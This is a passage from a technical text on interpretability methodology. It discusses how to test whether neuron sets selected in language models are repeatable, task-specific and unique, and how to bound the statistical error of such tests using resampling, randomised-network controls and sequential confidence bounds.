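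Testing a different prediction from the one the selector was built on can reduce the circularity. In a second experiment, the Transluce researchers studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 high-scoring neurons for this question, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. If the descriptions were right, multiplying a group's activations by some factor should change the answer in a particular way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states, and adjusting five of the six groups changed the top prediction. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases. Picking neurons by hand makes the experiment a weaker test of the selector, but a ranking that only predicted the drop in M would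 not predict which wrong answer appears.

Another option is to ablate a region chosen independently of any selection method. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) does this for models that estimate from ultrasound video how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The usual removal curves order parts of the image by the attribution under test. The paper instead ablates the heart's left ventricle to find out whether the model uses it, and only then checks whether the attribution highlights it. But ablating the ventricle in two frames and ablating it in the whole clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model used it.

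For neurons, the nearest equivalent is a set that other researchers have identified by a different method, such as the addition neurons that Shilov and colleagues used to check their scores. Such sets exist for only a few behaviours. The experiments used to find them may also have missed neurons, so a selector that picks different neurons isn't necessarily wrong.

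## Whether the set is repeatable, specific and unique

Two selectors can return different sets of neurons for the same prediction, and both sets can pass the removal tests. The tests don't show whether a set would be selected again on new examples, whether its neurons matter more for this task than for others, or whether it is the only set that works, so each of these needs a separate check.

### Reuse, necessity and the specificity gap

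Li and Subramani (2026) ran the first two checks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, sentences in which the model must supply the right name, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and science exam questions at two levels of difficulty.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored all the MLP neurons and kept the top 10 percent as that example's set, $C_i$. The task's common set $S$ consists of the neurons that appear in at least half of these 1,000 sets. Reuse is the average share of an example's set that belongs to the common set:

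$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If each example's set were a random tenth of the neurons, each neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 sets, and practically none would appear in 500. The common set would then be empty and reuse would be zero.

Necessity compares the damage from ablating $S$ with the damage from ablating a random set $R$ of the same size, drawn from the neurons outside $S$:

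$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}(R \text{ ablated}) - \text{accuracy}(S \text{ ablated})}{\text{accuracy}(\text{intact})}$$

If the intact model gets 80 percent right, and ablating $R$ and $S$ leaves 76 and 36 percent, necessity is 40/80 = 0.5.

The specificity gap brings in the other tasks. For a task $t$, the researchers ablate its own common set $S_t$ and then, in separate runs, the common set $S_u$ of each other task, always measuring how far accuracy on $t$ falls:

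$$\text{gap}_t = \text{drop}_t(S_t) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{u \neq t} \text{drop}_t(S_u)$$

If removing addition's own set lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing another task's set lowers it by 25 points on average, the gap is 35 points.

Li and Subramani scored neurons with RelP and with integrated gradients (the IG-inputs version). They then repeated the study with whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of neurons. The table gives the median reuse over models and tasks, and averages for the other measures.

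| Measure | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP | Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | Heads and blocks, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 3.9% | 4.5% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 36.1 points | 30.7 points | 1.6 points | 6.9 points |

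Few neurons recur across examples, but those that do matter a great deal, mostly for their own task. In Llama-3.2-3B, integrated gradients selected nearly 23,000 neurons for each addition problem, but the common set for addition had only 916, or 0.4 percent of the model's MLP neurons. The same heads and blocks recurred in most examples, but ablating one task's set harmed the other tasks almost as much as ablating their own sets did.

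The result for heads and blocks is partly due to the small number of blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and only 26 MLP blocks. With integrated gradients, the top tenth for each example contained 24 units, and on every task an average of at least 20 were MLP blocks. Two such sets are almost certain to overlap, and a model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task. In all five models, the average example's set included more than 60 percent of the blocks. The result is good evidence that a set made of whole blocks is too coarse to explain one task, but weaker evidence that different tasks use the same computation inside those blocks.

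### One prediction or the task

Suppose someone extracts a set of neurons from one addition problem and calls them the model's addition neurons. With reuse at about 4 percent, the name would be wrong for most of them because they would not belong to the common set. The extracted set could still explain the model's prediction on that one problem well. Oskin similarly found that most components in sufficient sets appeared for only one prediction.

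Reuse may be low partly because the sets are large. Each example's set contained a tenth of the model's neurons, far more than the 200 or so that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement, so many of the low-ranked neurons may be noise. The addition results in Llama-3.2-3B support this. When each problem's set contained only the top 1 percent of neurons, the common set was 13 percent as large as a single problem's set, compared with 4 percent when each contained the top 10 percent. On the colour questions, however, the figure was 24 percent for the smaller sets and 29 percent for the larger ones, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

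A common set can also miss the neurons that determine the predictions on individual examples. Ablating the common set of neurons for the name sentences left accuracy unchanged, the one clear exception to the specificity result. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features common to these sentences left accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating each sentence's own top tenth of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from sentence to sentence. The individual sets were at least four times as large as the common one, which accounts for some of the difference in damage but probably not all of it.

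An explanation of a single prediction needs a removal test on that prediction. The same set of neurons should also reappear when the researcher rewords the prompt or chooses another suitable counterfactual, but it only has to reappear on other problems if it is meant to explain the whole task. In that case, researchers should report how many examples each neuron helps with. When the threshold for counting a neuron as common was 85 percent of examples instead of 50, the common sets covered practically none of an example's set.

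### Repeating the selection

The usual way to check whether a selection is repeatable is the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new dataset from the original one by picking examples at random, with repeats allowed, until it is as large as the original. The researcher then reruns the whole selection and repeats this many times. The Jaccard index measures how well two of the resulting sets agree:

$$J(S_1, S_2) = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

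In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the dataset and repeated the selection 100 times for each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They selected connections between components rather than neurons. The average overlap between sets was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts. The lower overlap from resampling is surprising, because two resamples of one dataset share more examples than two new datasets do, and the cause isn't clear.

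Part of the instability comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 small by intervening on it, and found that the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. When they used a gradient approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A small change in a connection's average score can then move it across the cut-off, and so into or out of the set.

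They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a set stable. This standard is harsh for small sets. If two sets of six neurons differ in one member, they share five of seven distinct neurons, an overlap of 0.71. A set needs at least nine members to keep an overlap of 0.8 when one is exchanged. The index also treats all members alike, so a set with a stable core can score as low as one whose members all vary. Listing how often each neuron was selected avoids both problems. When individual neurons have tiny effects, the selection may repeat only at the level of groups, such as the groups of about 100 that Mishra needed.

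Changing the selection method can change the set more than changing the data does. In Li and Subramani's study, the common sets from integrated gradients and RelP had an average overlap of 0.16 for neurons. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with that overlap share about 276. Two random sets of that size in Llama-3.2-3B would share about four, so the methods agree far more than chance would predict, but most neurons in each set are missing from the other. The overlap exceeded 0.3 only on the addition task. The same two methods chose mostly the same neurons for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, so their overlap may be much larger near the top of a ranking or on simple tasks.

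Low overlap between methods doesn't mean that one is wrong. Two very different selections of rows made Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests equally well. But if a conclusion depends on particular neurons, the researcher should check that a second method also selects them.

### What can distort a specificity gap

The specificity gap for one task compares how different sets affect that task, but doesn't measure how the task's own set affects other tasks. Ablating a set like the five neurons whose removal broke LLaVA ruins every task, yet the set would still produce a large gap for the task it came from if the other tasks' sets did little damage. Testing every set on every task fixes this, because one can then compare both the effects of different sets on one task and the effects of one set on different tasks. An average gap over all the tasks, such as the 29.4 points for neurons, doesn't have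 this problem. It equals the average drop from a task's own set minus the average drop from the other tasks' sets, whichever comparison one uses.

The sets also differ in size. In Llama-3.2-3B, the common set for the colour questions had about 6,800 neurons, while those for the other tasks averaged about 1,200. Ablating more neurons tends to do more damage, so the colour set could look specific just because it is larger. But size can't explain the results for the harder science questions in Gemma-2-2B. Their common set had only 173 neurons, while those for the other tasks averaged about 2,600. Ablating it still reduced the model's accuracy on those questions by at least 55 percent, while ablating the other tasks' sets reduced it by at most 31 percent on average.

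An average over other tasks can hide a large drop on a similar task. The common neurons for the two sets of science questions had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56, while other pairs of tasks hardly overlapped. An engineer who wants to edit one behaviour without changing similar ones should therefore report the largest drop on any other task as well as the average. The average gap also depends on the cut-off. It fell to 18.1 points with integrated gradients and 14.8 with RelP when each example supplied its top 30 percent of neurons instead of its top 10 percent.

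The random control used for the necessity score has the same total number of neurons as the common set but not the same number in each layer, which may make the control easier to beat. The specificity gap is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares sets from the same selector.

### When several sets pass

Even a repeatable and specific set may not be the only one that works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example.

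That 2025 paper describes a network in which two neurons, $n_1$ and $n_2$, both copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Keeping only $n_1$, only $n_2$, or both reproduces the output on every input. Preferring the smallest set rules out the pair but gives no reason to choose one neuron over the other, because exchanging them leaves the network unchanged.

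A different experiment does single out one set. When the input is 0, forcing $n_1$ to 1 changes the network's output to 1. An explanation that contains only $n_2$ wrongly predicts that the output stays at 0. Forcing $n_2$ to 1 rules out the explanation that contains only $n_1$ in the same way, so only the pair predicts every result. The five-neuron example had the same ambiguity, since two of its sets passed a keep-only test, each using a different one of two interchangeable neurons.

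Larger networks have many more alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and for each of these an average of 536 consistent ways to describe its neurons as logic gates. In part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 subnetworks passed.

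These counts overstate the ambiguity about neurons. A network with six hidden neurons has only 64 subsets of neurons, so some of the 85 subnetworks must use the same neurons and differ only in their connections. The descriptions are the more serious problem, because a researcher could find the right neurons and still attribute the wrong algorithm to them. Choosing the sparsest subnetwork still left more than one explanation. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained the network on up to four logic functions at once, perhaps because a network that computes more functions has fewer spare neurons. Nobody can run the exhaustive count on a language model, so we don't know how far the problem extends there.

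Researchers should therefore claim only what their search supports. A set that passes a keep-only test is sufficient, given the replacement values and whatever parts of the network kept running. Calling it "the mechanism" also implies that no other set would have passed. If several sets are known to pass, researchers should report them together and separate the neurons that appear in all of them from those that can replace one another. A neuron that appears in every known set may still be missing from a passing set that nobody has found.

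Whether uniqueness matters depends on the use. Méloux and colleagues point out that one can take a pragmatic view and require only that an explanation predict or control the network. An engineer who wants to stop a behaviour can use any set of neurons that reliably does so. An auditor who wants to rule out that a defendant's postcode influenced a prediction has to look beyond the first sufficient set, because the postcode could have acted through another.

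### Interactions that single changes cannot detect

Changing neurons one at a time leaves another kind of ambiguity. Suppose neuron $a$ feeds neuron $b$, which copies it, and both are 0 on the original input. Two formulas for the metric are

$$M = a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad M = a + b + a(b - a)$$

If a researcher changes $a$, the extra term is zero because $b$ changes to the same value. If the researcher changes only $b$, the term is zero because $a$ stays at 0. So no experiment that changes one neuron at a time can distinguish the formulas. The researcher can distinguish them by setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 2 together, since the first formula then gives 3 and the second gives 4.

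In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) counted how many such differences single changes can't detect, for formulas with terms up to the third degree and components with linear connections. With two components, two formulas can differ in 10 independent ways, and single changes miss 3 of them (30 percent). With five components, single changes miss 40 of 56 (71 percent).

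Connections in trained models aren't exactly linear, and in 185 runs on three language models, single changes always showed at least some sign of a difference of this kind, but they were often a poor way to detect one. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers changed both components together.

A direct test needs four measurements. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the value of M with the first component set to $u$ and the second to $v$, and let 0 stand for a component's original value. The contrast is

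$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

It is zero if the second component has the same effect whether or not the first has changed. For $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, the first formula gives $3 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 0$, and the second gives $4 - 0 - 2 + 0 = 2$.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small's name movers and to the earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered a name mover's effect by only 2.6 percent of its typical size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17 percent. The change was also small on 24 new prompts. The experiment fixed the name mover's output, so it doesn't measure how the earlier head changes that output. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

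In this case the two effects nearly add up, but the researchers needed the joint runs to find out. When they fitted a third-degree formula to the single changes alone, its predictions of the contrast had a median error of 7.45 logits, while predicting no interaction gave an error of 0.01. For a set of neurons, researchers can use the same four measurements to test whether scores from separate ablations still hold after another member of the set has changed.

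### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number, to warn others against doing the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a similar warning applies to methods for explaining neural networks, because many of them find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

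In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive from the activations in each layer of BERT. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated this with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights, no layer of the trained model was reliably better than the random ones. Random layers can pass on information that is already in the words of a review, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that training created a sentiment detector.

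A ranking of neurons by selectivity has the same weakness, since some neurons will come out on top even in a network that has learned nothing. To check a result, the researcher runs the entire procedure on $B$ randomised copies of the network and compares the real score $T$ with the scores $T_b$ from the copies:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

If none of the 20 copies reaches the real score, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If three do, $p$ is 4/21, or 0.19, and chance remains a reasonable explanation.

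The control suits claims about what a network has learned, such as "these neurons detect sentiment". It is less suited to testing whether an attribution score is accurate, because an untrained network also computes an output, and a good score should predict the effects of ablation there too. The keep-only and removal scores can also be unreliable in an untrained network, because they divide by the change in M when every candidate is ablated, and that change may be very small.

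Randomising every weight is also an easy standard to beat. The paper suggests alternatives for narrower questions, such as randomising only one block, shuffling the labels, or using a copy of the network from partway through training. Several of these need no retraining. None of them tests uniqueness, since a set can pass all these comparisons and still be one of many that work.

### Choosing and testing on different data

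Measured effects overstate the true effects of the best-scoring neurons, because some of those neurons scored well by chance. Suppose 1,000 neurons have no effect on M, but noise gives their measured effects a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The ten neurons with the highest measured effects will average about 0.27 logits on the data used to choose them and about zero on new data. Li and Subramani avoided this problem by selecting neurons on 1,000 examples and measuring accuracy on 200 others.

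Researchers must make every choice without using the test examples. If they use those examples to decide how many neurons to keep, which baseline to use or which of several selectors to report, the test result is no longer unbiased. The test examples should also differ from the earlier ones in the ways the claim is meant to cover. A set chosen on one sentence template and tested on the same template with different names may work only for that template. Kadu and colleagues drew the prompts for their second experiment from eight templates they had not used before, and registered their criteria in advance.

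For a single prediction, there are no other examples to hold out, but the researcher can still choose the set using one group of counterfactuals or replacement values and test it with another.

### Bounds that allow for checking along the way

A test on new data still has sampling error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes how to put bounds on it for any score between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true average lies within

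$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. With 200 examples and 95 percent confidence, this is ±0.096, or almost ten percentage points of accuracy. A bound of ±0.05 needs 738 examples. The formula is conservative, but it gives a reason not to interpret differences of two or three points between sets on a test of this size.

It also assumes that nobody looks at the result early. Researchers often check after 100 tests, continue if the score is disappointing and stop once it is good enough, which makes a favourable error more likely. Asiaee uses bounds that hold simultaneously for every number of tests. The simplest version replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ after $n$ tests, so the total error allowance never exceeds $\delta$. After 200 tests the bound is ±0.19, twice as wide as before.

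A second version gives much tighter bounds when the scores vary little. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, it starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on whether the next score $Y_t$ will be above or below $m$. The money after $n$ tests is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

where $\lambda_t$ sets the size and direction of each bet before the score is known. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair and the money has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out every $m$ for which it does.

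Asiaee tested a set of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the name sentences. Restoring these heads' original activations in a run on an altered prompt recovered an average of 97 percent of the model's preference for the right name. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the true average was at least 90 percent, and 357 to establish that it was at least 95 percent. The simpler method needed 1,875 tests for the first claim and had not established the second after 2,000. Asiaee clipped each recovery score to lie between 0 and 1, so a set that recovered more than the full preference would get a perfect score. A researcher should report how often clipping occurred. The bounds apply only to the chosen score, inputs and interventions, and Asiaee says they can't establish whether the explanation is the right one.

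Trying many sets and reporting the best requires a further correction. The simplest is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidate sets, $K$. For 100 candidates, this makes the fixed-sample bound about 1.5 times as wide. Another option is to choose the best set using some of the examples and test only that set on the others.

To compare two sets, the researcher should run both on the same inputs with the same interventions and bound the difference between their results. The effect of inputs that are hard for both sets then largely cancels out. In an image network, Asiaee compared two ways of simplifying a layer and found a difference of 0.033 in how often the simplified network matched the original. The simpler bound on this difference was ±0.067, so it could not rule out a difference of zero. The betting bound was ±0.016, which was narrow enough to show that one method was better under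 that test.
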